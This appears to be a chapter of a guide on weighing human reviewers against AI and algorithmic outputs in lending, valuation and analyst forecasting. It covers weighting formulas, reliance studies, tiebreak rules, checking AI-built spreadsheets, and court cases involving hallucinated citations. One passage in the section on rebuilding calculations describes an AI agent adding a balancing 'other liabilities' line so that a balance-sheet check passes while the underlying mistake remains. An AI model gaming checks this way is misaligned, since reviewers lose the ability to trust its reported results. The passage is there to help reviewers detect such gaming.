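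A high weight on the AI's output is fine if the AI is accurate. Once the firm knows the outcomes, it can calculate the weight separately for cases where the output was closer to the truth and cases where the reviewer's initial estimate was closer. A reviewer with a weight of 0.6 in both groups moves towards the AI without being able to tell its good outputs from its bad ones.

### The best weight on the AI

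The best weight depends on how large the human reviewer's and the AI's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated. Let σ<sub>h</sub> be the standard deviation of the reviewer's errors, σ<sub>a</sub> that of the AI's errors, and ρ the correlation between them. When ρ is 0, the two sets of errors have no linear relationship, and when ρ is near 1, the reviewer and the AI nearly always miss in the same direction. The calculation assumes that neither is too high or too low on average, so the firm should correct any consistent bias first.

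If the AI gets a weight of *w* and the reviewer gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error, which is its standard deviation squared, is:

*w*²σ<sub>a</sub>² + (1 − *w*)²σ<sub>h</sub>² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>a</sub>

The variance is at its lowest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero:

2*w*σ<sub>a</sub>² − 2(1 − *w*)σ<sub>h</sub>² + 2(1 − 2*w*)ρσ<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>a</sub> = 0

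Solving for *w* gives the best weight on the AI:

*w* = (σ<sub>h</sub>² − ρσ<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>a</sub>) / (σ<sub>h</sub>² + σ<sub>a</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>a</sub>)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valuer's errors have a standard deviation of 12% and the model's 8%. The result then depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | Best weight on the AI | Error at the best weight | Error if they split the difference |
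|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 8.0% | 9.2% |

If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, weighting the valuer's and the model's estimates by the formula reduces the error from the model's 8% to 7.5%, even though the valuer is much less accurate. A simple average of the two has an error of 8.1%, slightly worse than the model's alone. At a correlation of 0.67, the ratio of the model's error to the valuer's (8/12), the valuer's estimate adds nothing. Above that, the formula gives the AI a weight of more than 1, and the firm should just use the AI's output.

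Reducing the correlation between the valuer's errors and the model's can lower the combined error more than improving the valuer's accuracy. If the correlation is 0.3, cutting the valuer's error from 12% to 10% would lower the combined error to 7.1%, while removing the correlation would lower it to 6.7%. A valuer who works from the same recent sales as the model will share many of its errors, even without seeing its output. Inspecting the building or talking to its tenants is more likely to produce an estimate with different errors.

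Seeing the output first increases the overlap between the valuer's errors and the model's. Suppose the correlation would have been 0.3, but the valuer moves 60% of the way towards the model's figure after seeing it. The valuer's own error falls from 12% to 7.7%, which looks like an improvement, but the correlation rises to about 0.81. If the firm doesn't know about this shift and gives the model its usual weight of 0.77, it counts the model twice. The valuer's own evidence then gets 9% of the total weight when it should get 23%. The combined error rises only from 7.5% to 7.7%, but this assumes that the valuer still inspects the building as carefully after seeing a figure that looks certain. If the valuer gathers less evidence, their view adds even less to the model's.

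To estimate the correlation, the firm needs past cases that record the initial estimate, the output and the outcome. If 50 cases give a correlation of 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5, which puts the best weight between about 0.70 and 0.88. If the true correlation is 0.3, any weight in that range gives an error of 7.5% or 7.6%, so a rough estimate is good enough. The valuer must still decide whether the combined figure is a reasonable conclusion and take responsibility for it.

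### Relying on a poor algorithm

People can give weight to an algorithm that makes their forecasts worse. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2022), 288 students at Osaka University forecast share prices 30 days ahead from a chart of the previous 12 months. They entered their own forecasts, then saw an algorithm's forecast for each share and submitted a final one. The researchers told about half of them that the algorithm's average error was 4.9% and the others that it was 18.4%.

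Some participants had no practice, so they had no clear idea of their own accuracy. When free to choose any final figure, they gave the good algorithm a weight of 0.52 and the bad one 0.47, a difference that could be due to chance. For those with the bad algorithm, average error rose from 8.7% to 10.1%.

Another group practised on ten charts and learned that their own average error was about 8%. They could infer that they were much more accurate than the algorithm with the 18.4% error, but they still gave it a weight of 0.17. Giving it that weight raised their average error from 8.2% to 8.7%.

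A weight of 0.17 is close to the 0.16 or so that the formula would have given the algorithm if its errors and the participants' had been unrelated. But neither could foresee the news that moved the shares over the next 30 days, so their errors must have overlapped to some extent. That overlap lowers the best weight, which for an algorithm this poor is zero above a correlation of about 0.44. A second forecast can therefore make final forecasts worse even when reviewers give it little weight. A firm can check its records to see whether its reviewers' final forecasts beat their initial ones.

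Participants relied less on the bad algorithm with practice, even though the experiment lasted less than an hour, so professionals who received regular feedback might learn to ignore such a tool. They would need to see their own results beside the tool's, and many firms don't keep the records for this.

### When the reviewer knows something the model doesn't

The formula gives the best weight for an average case, but this building has a failing roof. Combining the model's £4.0 million with the valuer's £3.5 million at a weight of 0.77 on the model gives about £3.88 million. The £2.8 million loan is 72% of that value, within the lender's 75% limit. But the valuer knows that the model's figure is for a building with a roof in ordinary condition. If a new roof costs £300,000, the valuer can reduce the model's figure to £3.7 million before combining the two. The same weights then give about £3.65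 million, which puts the loan at 77% of the value and over the limit.

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in which participants predicted demand with an algorithm's help. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had useful private information, so they relied on it too much when they had such information and too little when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. If a valuation screen listed its inputs as floor area, age, location and recent sales, for example, the valuer would see that the roof's condition was missing.

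A firm can also ask people only for an estimate and leave the final calculation to a formula. One such method, by Flicker (2025) and described in the same introduction, corrects managers' forecasts for bias before using them to set stock levels. In eight experiments, it did better than both people's own orders and the comparison algorithms.

*The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment in loan evaluation, examined how people recognise when to depart from an algorithm. Human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together under four arrangements. The evaluators had either limited or rich information, and either saw or didn't see the algorithm's rationale, meaning the main factors behind its recommendation. In all four arrangements, the joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. The experiment varied what evaluators saw but not when they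 saw it, so it didn't test whether recording a view first would have helped.

Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate and the gain came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. Evaluators were more likely to disagree, and to be right, when the algorithm's output seemed contradictory. An invented example is an output that recommends refusing a borrower but lists years of punctual repayment among the main reasons for refusal. Showing evaluators the rationale hardly increased the number of disagreements, but it made them more accurate. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

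Lu describes the effect on fairness as a change in the balance of mistakes. The joint decisions rejected fewer borrowers who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who went on to default. This is fairer to applicants who would otherwise have been wrongly rejected, but it doesn't show whether men and women, for example, benefited equally. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, a related experiment with a large Asian microloan company, gender gaps shrank when evaluators had both extensive information and the algorithm's explanations. Their decisions also led to fewer defaults than the algorithm's alone.

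Both experiments suggest that reviewers need enough information about the case to notice what the model has missed. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that loan officers added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information, such as what a borrower explains in conversation.

### Combining yes-or-no decisions

A loan officer who can only approve or refuse can't take a weighted average of two answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule for such decisions. A person and an AI judge the case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

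Berger and colleagues simulated this rule with more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, in fields such as medical diagnosis and misinformation but not finance. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When the AI correctly disagreed with someone's first judgement, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. The rule was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. People who saw wrong advice that conflicted with their own judgement rejected it 80% of the time. The tiebreaker did so only 47% of the time, because people tended to find the same cases difficult. The rule was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

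Whether the rule also beats the AI alone depends on how good the people are. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, loan specialists without AI were right 67.8% of the time and the AI 82%. If all their errors were independent, the rule would be right in three situations:

| First specialist | AI | Tiebreaker | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | 55.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8.3% |
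| Wrong | Right | Right | 17.9% |

The total is 81.8%, about the same as the AI alone, and any overlap between the specialists' errors and the AI's would probably lower it. The rule would improve on the 69.8% that the specialists achieved with the AI's full score, but that lender would get about the same accuracy from the AI without paying specialists. The rule is more useful where officers are about as accurate as the model and use different information.

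The second opinion also takes time. In the ten datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases. At those rates, the earlier lender, which has 150 borderline applications a month and spends 15 minutes reviewing each, would need another 8 to 18 hours a month on top of the 38 its officers already spend. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tiebreakers, since they see only a minority of cases and the rule helps most when the tiebreaker is good.

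### Share analysts and AI

Before LLMs were widely used, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran an influential test of combining analysts with a machine. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, they trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators, and it beat most human analysts. They then added the human analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs. According to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), the combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and did better than the AI-only model in most years.

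The published version, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), reports that the combination also substantially reduced extreme errors. Analysts did better than the AI where institutional knowledge was crucial, as with companies that were in financial distress or had many intangible assets. The AI did better where information was clear but extensive. The model calculated how much weight to give the analysts' forecasts, which they had made without seeing its output. The results therefore support combining independent views, but are weaker evidence about analysts who can see the AI's forecast while they work.

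Research since then suggests that analysts' views are becoming less independent of AI. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave ten LLMs investor surveys about environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. The LLMs forecast that ESG portfolios would return 6.6% a year over ten years, compared with 5.2% for individual American investors. The LLMs' forecasts also varied far less, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point compared with four to five for the investors.

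Li and Yu then examined more than 36,000 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024, using software that detects AI-written text. After analysts began using LLMs, they became more optimistic than their peers about companies with high ESG scores, and slightly less optimistic about those with low scores. The analysts chose when to start using LLMs, so something else may explain part of the change, but the change is in the same direction as the bias in the models' own output.

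If many analysts rely on similar LLMs, their average forecast will become less accurate even if each analyst is as good as before. If ten analysts each have an error of 12%, the error of their average is about 7.3% when the correlation between their errors is 0.3, but about 9.6% when it is 0.6. An investor who checks an LLM's forecast against that average should also expect the two to agree more often when both are wrong.

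## Checking the data, reasoning and arithmetic behind an output

A tool with a good test record can still be wrong about a particular company or building. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than six in ten financial services professionals believe flawed AI content has reached clients. *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that a quarter of executives admitted that AI errors in financial reporting had reached external audiences. Both figures depend on what people noticed and were willing to report, so they are a rough guide to the true rates.

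To check an output, a reviewer traces its main inputs to their sources, confirms dates and units, recomputes the result outside the AI tool, and varies the main assumptions to see how the result changes. The reviewer can also reword the question and ask it again, or compare the answer with the result of a second method. Doing all this for every number could take longer than the original work, so the reviewer first has to decide which numbers matter.

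### Ranking the inputs

Suppose the lender in the earlier office example asks an AI agent to value the building from its rent, and the agent's spreadsheet has 60 inputs. All the numbers are invented. If each input has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 45%. Tracing every input would take five hours at five minutes each.

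Most of those errors would barely change the valuation. To rank the inputs, the reviewer takes each in turn, works out what the true figure would be if the agent had made a common mistake, and recalculates the valuation with the other inputs unchanged. The agent multiplied 16,000 square feet by a yearly rent of £20 a square foot and subtracted £40,000 of running costs. It then divided the remaining £280,000 by a yield of 7%, the yearly return a buyer would expect, to get £4.0 million.

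| Input | Agent's figure | True figure, and the agent's mistake | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 16,000 sq ft | 14,000 sq ft (agent included the lobby and stairs) | £3.43 million |
| Yield | 7% | 8% (agent used sales of newer buildings) | £3.50 million |
| Rent per sq ft | £20 | £18 (agent used the advertised rent) | £3.54 million |
| Running costs | £40,000 | £46,000 (agent used an old budget) | £3.91 million |
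| Insurance, within running costs | £3,000 | £4,500 (agent used an old quote) | £3.98 million |

The loan breaches the lender's limit if the building is worth less than about £3.73 million. A mistake in any one of the first three inputs would be enough to bring the value below that, so the reviewer should trace those first. The last two would not change the decision even if both were wrong.

If the reviewer traces the ten most influential inputs, there is still about a 40% chance of an error among the other 50, but such an error is unlikely to change the decision. Errors may also come in groups. An agent that misreads a table in thousands of pounds as pounds could get a dozen inputs wrong at once, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of the rest. If 10 of the remaining 50 inputs shared such a fault, a random sample of 10 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one.

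Ranking the inputs can't reveal one that the agent left out. Before opening the spreadsheet, the reviewer should list what ought to affect the value, such as the condition of the roof or a lease about to expire. The reviewer should then check the spreadsheet for anything missing.

### Tracing figures to their sources

The reviewer finds each chosen input in its original document. The signed lease, for example, would show whether the tenant pays the £20 a square foot that the agent may have taken from a brochure. The reviewer also confirms what the figure measures, its date and its unit. A table in a company's accounts may be in thousands or millions, cover six months or twelve, or contain figures that the company later restated. For a valuation as at a past date, the source must have existed by then, or the figure may introduce look-ahead bias.

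A reference that looks right may still be false. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. In June, *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that KPMG had withdrawn a report that appeared to contain numerous hallucinations (plausible but false statements generated by AI). In July, *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors* (Umesh, 2026) relayed the Financial Times' finding that PwC reports on AI and electric vehicles contained fabricated citations and misattributed material. These reports were not valuations, but an AI-written credit memo could likewise cite a comparable sale that never happened.

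Courts have excluded experts for similar mistakes. Most recently, in August, a federal court in Tacoma rejected a report with invented academic citations, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). Even a minor use of AI can introduce an error. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes a copyright case in which an expert for Anthropic used the company's model, Claude, to format citations. One formatted citation linked to a real article but described one that did not exist, and a manual check missed the error. A reviewer should therefore trace the figures in the final version of a memo, after any AI tool has tidied it.

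Professional bodies treat checking an output as an existing duty. The American Society of Appraisers (2026) states that appraisers have long had a duty to verify the information behind a valuation, and that this should not change when they use AI. The accounting body AICPA & CIMA points out that expert witnesses already have to verify and understand their staff's work.

### Rebuilding the calculation

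Once the main inputs are right, the reviewer recomputes the result in a blank spreadsheet or on a calculator. Asking the agent to confirm its own arithmetic is a poor substitute. For the office building, the recalculation takes a minute. For a company valuation, the reviewer can rebuild one year of the forecast and the final discounting, then compare both with the agent's figures.

*How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales, gives a checklist for AI-built spreadsheets. It covers hidden rows and sheets, links to other files, debt balances that turn negative by mistake, and sales forecasts that exceed what a factory could produce. AI tools are also prone to changing a formula partway across a forecast, so the reviewer should compare the first year's formula with those for later years.

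A balance sheet that balances is weak evidence of accuracy if the agent forced it to balance. Suppose assets come to £50 million and liabilities and equity to £47 million. An agent can add a line called "other liabilities", calculated as the difference, and the check will pass even though the mistake that caused the gap is still there. The reviewer needs to see how the spreadsheet calculates each balancing item.

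Changing the main assumptions shows how far the value could move and also tests the spreadsheet. If the reviewer lowers the rent from £20 to £18 and the value stays at £4.0 million, the agent has probably typed in a number where there should be a formula. ICAEW quotes Ian Schnoor, head of the Financial Modeling Institute, describing how he asked an AI tool whether a spreadsheet had links to other files. The tool got it wrong and corrected itself only when he pointed out the links.

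Schnoor says the first strong AI-built models appeared in February 2026, so mechanical faults may become rarer. The larger risk may then be in the assumptions, which were the weaker part of the agents' work in Lu and colleagues' tests.

### Matter of Weber

A New York case shows how an expert can check the arithmetic and miss much larger errors in the inputs. In *Matter of Weber* (Surrogate's Court, Saratoga County, 2024), Owen Weber was the beneficiary of a family trust that owned a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas. The trustee, Weber's aunt, sold the house in January 2022 for $485,000. Weber argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money.

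Weber's expert, Charles Ranson, assumed that a sale in 2004 would have left $250,000, and estimated what that sum would be worth if it had been invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. Ranson used Microsoft Copilot, an LLM chatbot, to cross-check the calculations, but could not recall the prompt, identify Copilot's sources or explain how it worked.

The court itself asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in the fund on 31 December 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021, and got $949,070.97. Copilot gave $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000 when asked the same question on two other court computers. The court accepted that these differences were not large, but held that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability for producing evidence.

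All three answers could be wrong, even though they differ by only about 0.3%. The first implies growth of about 8.6% a year, which Ranson could have compared with the fund's published returns in a few minutes.

The court found much larger problems in Ranson's inputs. The trust did not take over the house until January 2008, more than three years after Ranson's start date. Ranson allowed $20,000 for the costs of the sale, while the actual sale cost $38,070. The damages calculation also left out the $485,000 that the trust received in 2022. A rough calculation, using Copilot's first answer and assuming steady growth, shows how much each problem could matter:

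| Problem | Approximate effect | Share of $949,071 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between Copilot's answers | $2,800 | 0.3% |
| Sale costs of $20,000, not $38,070 | $69,000 | 7% |
| Starting in December 2004, not January 2008 | $213,000 | 22% |
| Leaving out the 2022 sale | $485,000 | 51% |

These effects overlap, so they can't simply be added up, and an earlier sale at a lower price might have cost less than $38,070. Checking the growth calculation could not have revealed the wrong start date or the missing sale, because the check would have used the same inputs. Ranson could have found both errors by checking the trust's records.

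The court found no breach of duty by the trustee, and it rejected the damages figure before it discussed AI. It then held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence, and that courts should hold a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method used to produce it. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that no special rule was needed, because experts already have to show their work, whether they use a spreadsheet or a chatbot. Most of Ranson's errors would have been just as serious without Copilot, which supports that view.

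In a later case, *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a federal court refused to exclude an expert who wrote a report from decades of experience and then used an LLM to confirm the findings, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025). Ranson also used AI as a cross-check, but on an analysis that was already unsound. The practice is not rare. FTI Consulting's *The Use of AI Tools in Valuation and Damages Assessments* (2025) reports that 9% of respondents to a June 2025 poll at a Canadian valuers' conference said they used AI for maths checks.

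### Asking again and using a second method

ICAEW suggests asking an AI tool the same question in slightly different words and comparing the answers. If the agent values the office building at £4.0 million and then at £3.3 million, the reviewer knows that its method is unstable and can look for the assumption that changed. Two answers of £4.0 million are only weak evidence that the valuation is right, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

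When a reviewer asks a model to check its answer, the request should not contain that answer. *The Damages Expert's New Blind Spot?* (Balisagar, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which a figure or opinion placed in the prompt shifted a model's output towards it, even when the researchers told the model to disregard it. Typing "confirm that £4.0 million is reasonable" therefore makes agreement more likely. Starting a new session and asking for a valuation from the documents is a fairer test.

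Asking a model a different question can reveal more than rewording the first one. Balisagar asked a model which long-run oil prices to use in a damages claim and got a competent list of well-known forecasters. The model mentioned those forecasters' past errors and reliance on overlapping data only after a second question, which asked about criticisms of them. In response to a fourth question, it gave alternatives to using a single price path in a discounted cash flow. The first answer gave no sign that anything was missing, so a manager reviewing an analyst's work should read the prompts as well as the result.

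Balisagar also warns that different models may share training data and so may make the same mistakes. A second LLM is therefore a weaker check than a different method applied to different evidence. For the office building, the reviewer could use recent sales. If similar buildings sold for £245 a square foot, 16,000 square feet would be worth £3.92 million, which seems to confirm the agent's £4.0 million. But a second method can't catch an error in an input it shares with the first, and both methods here use the same floor area. If the true area is 14,000 square feet, the sales method gives £3.43 million, and both original valuations were about half a million pounds too high.

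### Different checks for a credit score

Some of these checks suit an LLM's work much better than a statistical score:

| Check | Statistical score or AVM figure | LLM's spreadsheet or memo |
|---|---|---|
| Trace inputs | Compare the data on file with the borrower's or building's documents | Open each cited source and find the figure |
| Recompute | Possible only if the supplier discloses the formula | Rebuild the main calculation separately |
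| Change assumptions | Correct one input and run the model again | Change one input and watch the result |
| Ask again | Of little use, since a fixed model gives the same answer | Useful for finding unstable answers |
| Second method | Compare with another model or a manual assessment | Compare with a method that uses other evidence |

A reviewer's time on a credit score is best spent checking the data. In the logistic regression described earlier, a sum of −3 gave a default probability of 4.7%. If a debt the borrower has already repaid added 0.6 to that sum, removing it lowers the sum to −3.6 and the probability to 2.7%. The model worked correctly both times, so running it again on the same data would not have revealed the error.

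A reviewer also needs to know what a score measures. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a patent case decided in Delaware in March 2025, a damages expert relied on a "Combined Patent Impact" score from a supplier, Derwent. Panitch Schwarze's *Experts Must Understand Their Sources of Supporting Information* recounts that the expert had no understanding of how Derwent determined the score, so the score could not be tested. Derwent's software had also apparently listed the wrong company, Medtronic, as the owner of one of the patents. An easy check of the owner's name would have shown that something was wrong.

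The same expert understood a second tool, IPlytics, but the court found the expert's use of it unreliable too. As Dyer and colleagues explain, the expert gave equal weight to each of the tool's factors, including the number of inventors, without showing why any of them affected a patent's value. The court objected to a score the expert could not explain and weights the expert could not justify. Panitch Schwarze concludes that damages experts should not rely on AI outputs at all, which goes further than the ruling requires.

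### What an explanation can show

Many tools explain their outputs. A credit score usually comes with a list of the facts that affected it most. A loan officer can use the list to decide which facts to verify first, but it doesn't show whether those facts are true or whether the model gives them the right weight. An LLM's written reasons may not describe how it reached its figure, but a reviewer can still check their claims about the company or building.

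Explanations of an AI's output can change people's decisions without improving them. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked participants to judge people's occupations from short biographies and an AI's recommendation. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Participants overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes when those words related to gender. They tended to accept stereotyped mistakes when the words seemed relevant to the job. The explanations did not help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A loan officer might likewise trust a wrong credit score because its listed reasons sound sensible.

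*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an AI's explanations rarely improve decisions because they rarely let people verify its answer. An explanation should help when checking it is easier than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern when people solved mazes with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's route made people less likely to accept wrong answers in hard mazes, where following a marked route is much easier than finding one.

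More recent results from finance are consistent with the idea that explanations help when they make an output easy to check. In *The Power of Disagreement*, the algorithm's main reasons helped loan evaluators, and a contradiction between reasons and recommendation is quick to spot. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the written rationale had no detectable effect on pension savers, who would have needed to analyse the products themselves to judge it. Neither experiment tested ease of checking directly, so this interpretation is plausible but unproven.

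A firm should ask AI tools for explanations that reviewers can check quickly. A reviewer can verify "Rent of £20 a square foot, lease, page 14" in a minute, while finding the rent in an 80-page lease could take half an hour. "Growth of 3% a year, reflecting a strong market position" is much less useful, because testing it requires the same research as forecasting the growth.

The same difference determines how much time AI saves. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI often has little net benefit in legal practice because its work must be verified by hand. IVSC's *On the Future of the Valuation and Damages Expert* similarly says that hours saved at the start may later be spent checking and tracing sources. Suppose a valuation takes 12 hours by hand. If an agent drafts it with page references, a reviewer might spend three hours tracing and recomputing figures and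 four on the growth and discount rates, which saves five hours. If the references are missing and the reviewer has to repeat eight hours of research before spending the same four on the rates, the work still takes 12 hours and the draft saves no time.

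## Deciding when to overrule the output

A reviewer who still disagrees with an AI output after checking it can override it, for example by approving a loan despite a score too low for approval or by reporting a lower value than the model's. The main argument against overrides is that they reduce accuracy wherever the model is better than the reviewer. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, the AI was more accurate than loan specialists working without it. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right about twice as often as the specialist in the cases where they disagreed, so overriding it in all those cases would make the results much worse.

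### Where people did worse than the model

The best evidence for this argument in lending comes from *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), which studied one of the ten largest US car-loan companies. The company introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either a human underwriter or the machine. About 140,000 of the applications became loans.

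The machine's loans were 10.2% (2.7 percentage points) more profitable than the human underwriters' loans, and their default rate was 6.8% (1.6 percentage points) lower. The machine also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, so some of the extra profit came from higher rates and not from choosing better borrowers. Many of the loans were still running, so Jansen and colleagues had to predict how many of those would default. But among the roughly 19,000 loans with complete records, the machine's loans were still 2.5 percentage points more profitable.

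At this company, people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones, meaning those whose outcome was hard to predict from the application. Many lenders send these hard cases to people and automate the easy ones. A hard case is a good one for human review only if the reviewer can find out something the model doesn't know.

The gap was also unusually wide just below one of the company's own limits. High-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and paid a higher rate. Lenders compete for these loans, and an underwriter could win more of them by offering a good price to risky borrowers just under the limit. In this range, the machine's loans had a three-year default rate 8 percentage points (38%) lower than the human underwriters' loans, and were 27.9% more profitable. Jansen and colleagues attribute this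 to a conflict of interest, since the underwriters had a reason to want the business even when the loan was poor.

This experiment compared people working alone with a machine working alone, so it did not test overrides directly. The best direct test comes from American courts, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, the sample included only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people. The review suggests that these six or so may have been better at picking out the relevant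 facts from the additional information they had.

People may also overrule the wrong outputs. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

### A slider for trade credit

Discretion has improved results in some lending studies. An early one, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), reports an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The companies subscribed to a service that used a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit limit. In November 2018 the service gave a randomly chosen half of the companies a slider to raise or lower the limit, and told them to use it if they had private information about the customer.

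Companies with the slider departed further from the recommended limits, but they did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, the share of their customers' debt that became overdue fell by 13% more than at the other companies. The improvement came almost entirely from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For public companies and private firms with such accounts, the model's limits worked just as well without the slider.

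They did worse than the model on customers that many suppliers were competing for. Companies with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in orders, so some of them may have knowingly accepted slower payment in exchange for sales. The model predicted only late payment and did not take sales into account. A firm may have good reason to accept slower payment, but it should record this as a commercial choice. If the record instead says "customer is lower risk than the score suggests", an analyst who reads it later would draw the wrong lesson.

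The experiment has some weaknesses. It followed payments for only two months, and the researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. One researcher sat on the scoring company's advisory board. Companies without the slider could also depart somewhat from the recommended limits, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than with none.

### People, then AI, then both

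According to Chen and colleagues, loan officers made the decisions at a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them without human review from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to work alongside the AI. A new 24% cap on interest rates had limited how much the AI could charge risky borrowers, and competition was pushing the company towards customers whose data were less informative.

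The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. The researchers examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, officers lent more than the AI recommended, at lower rates and for longer.

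The average loan earned ¥13,153 with the officers' changes, compared with an estimated ¥12,109 on the AI's terms. But the changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans, so the researchers looked at what distinguished the good changes from the bad ones. The table shows the difference in profit, in yuan per ¥100 lent, between loans with each feature and loans without it.

| Feature of the loan or the officer's notes | Share of loans | Difference in what the officer added |
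|---|---|---|
| Notes describe support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
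| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower already had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |

The most useful soft information was fairly specific. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. The AI had data on the debt but not on the reason for it. Another officer recorded that the borrower's son might help with repayments. Comments on business prospects, which are harder to verify, had a smaller effect. That effect became statistically uncertain when the researchers considered all the features together.

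Officers did badly when they reassessed data the AI had already used. Their changes were most costly on loans to borrowers who already had several others. These borrowers have complicated finances, which the AI was well equipped to analyse. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model". Local knowledge didn't help either, since officers did worse with borrowers from their own province, perhaps because they were more lenient.

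In July 2024 the company began including default rates in officers' performance reviews. After that, information about family support and business prospects added more to profits and shared origins did less damage, but second-guessing the AI led to larger losses. Officers who have more to lose from a bad loan may trust their own judgement more, even where the model performs better.

The overall gain of ¥1,044 per loan is the least certain result, because nobody knows what would have happened on the AI's terms. In a published discussion of Chen and colleagues, Miao Liu of Boston College objects to their assumption that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on those terms. Officers usually lent more and for longer than the AI recommended, which can cause a default. The assumption leaves out defaults caused this way, so larger loans may look more profitable than they were.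 When Chen and colleagues instead assumed that most borrowers would have borrowed the same amount under the AI's limit, the results were much weaker.

Liu also points out that the data exclude loans that officers refused. If officers approved doubtful borrowers only when they heard something encouraging, family support may look more valuable than it is. The differences between types of information are better evidence than the average gain, but they are still associations, not experimental results.

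### Random review at LendingClub

*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using random selection. LendingClub, an American platform that matched borrowers with investors, set interest rates by algorithm and randomly chose some borrowers for human review. Using applications from 2007 to 2020, the paper compares reviewed and unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles.

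Reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher rates. The reviewers' changes also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's estimate. A higher rate can itself push a borrower into default, so the researchers used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to test how far the higher rates had caused the defaults. They conclude that the reviewers had mainly detected risk that the algorithm missed.

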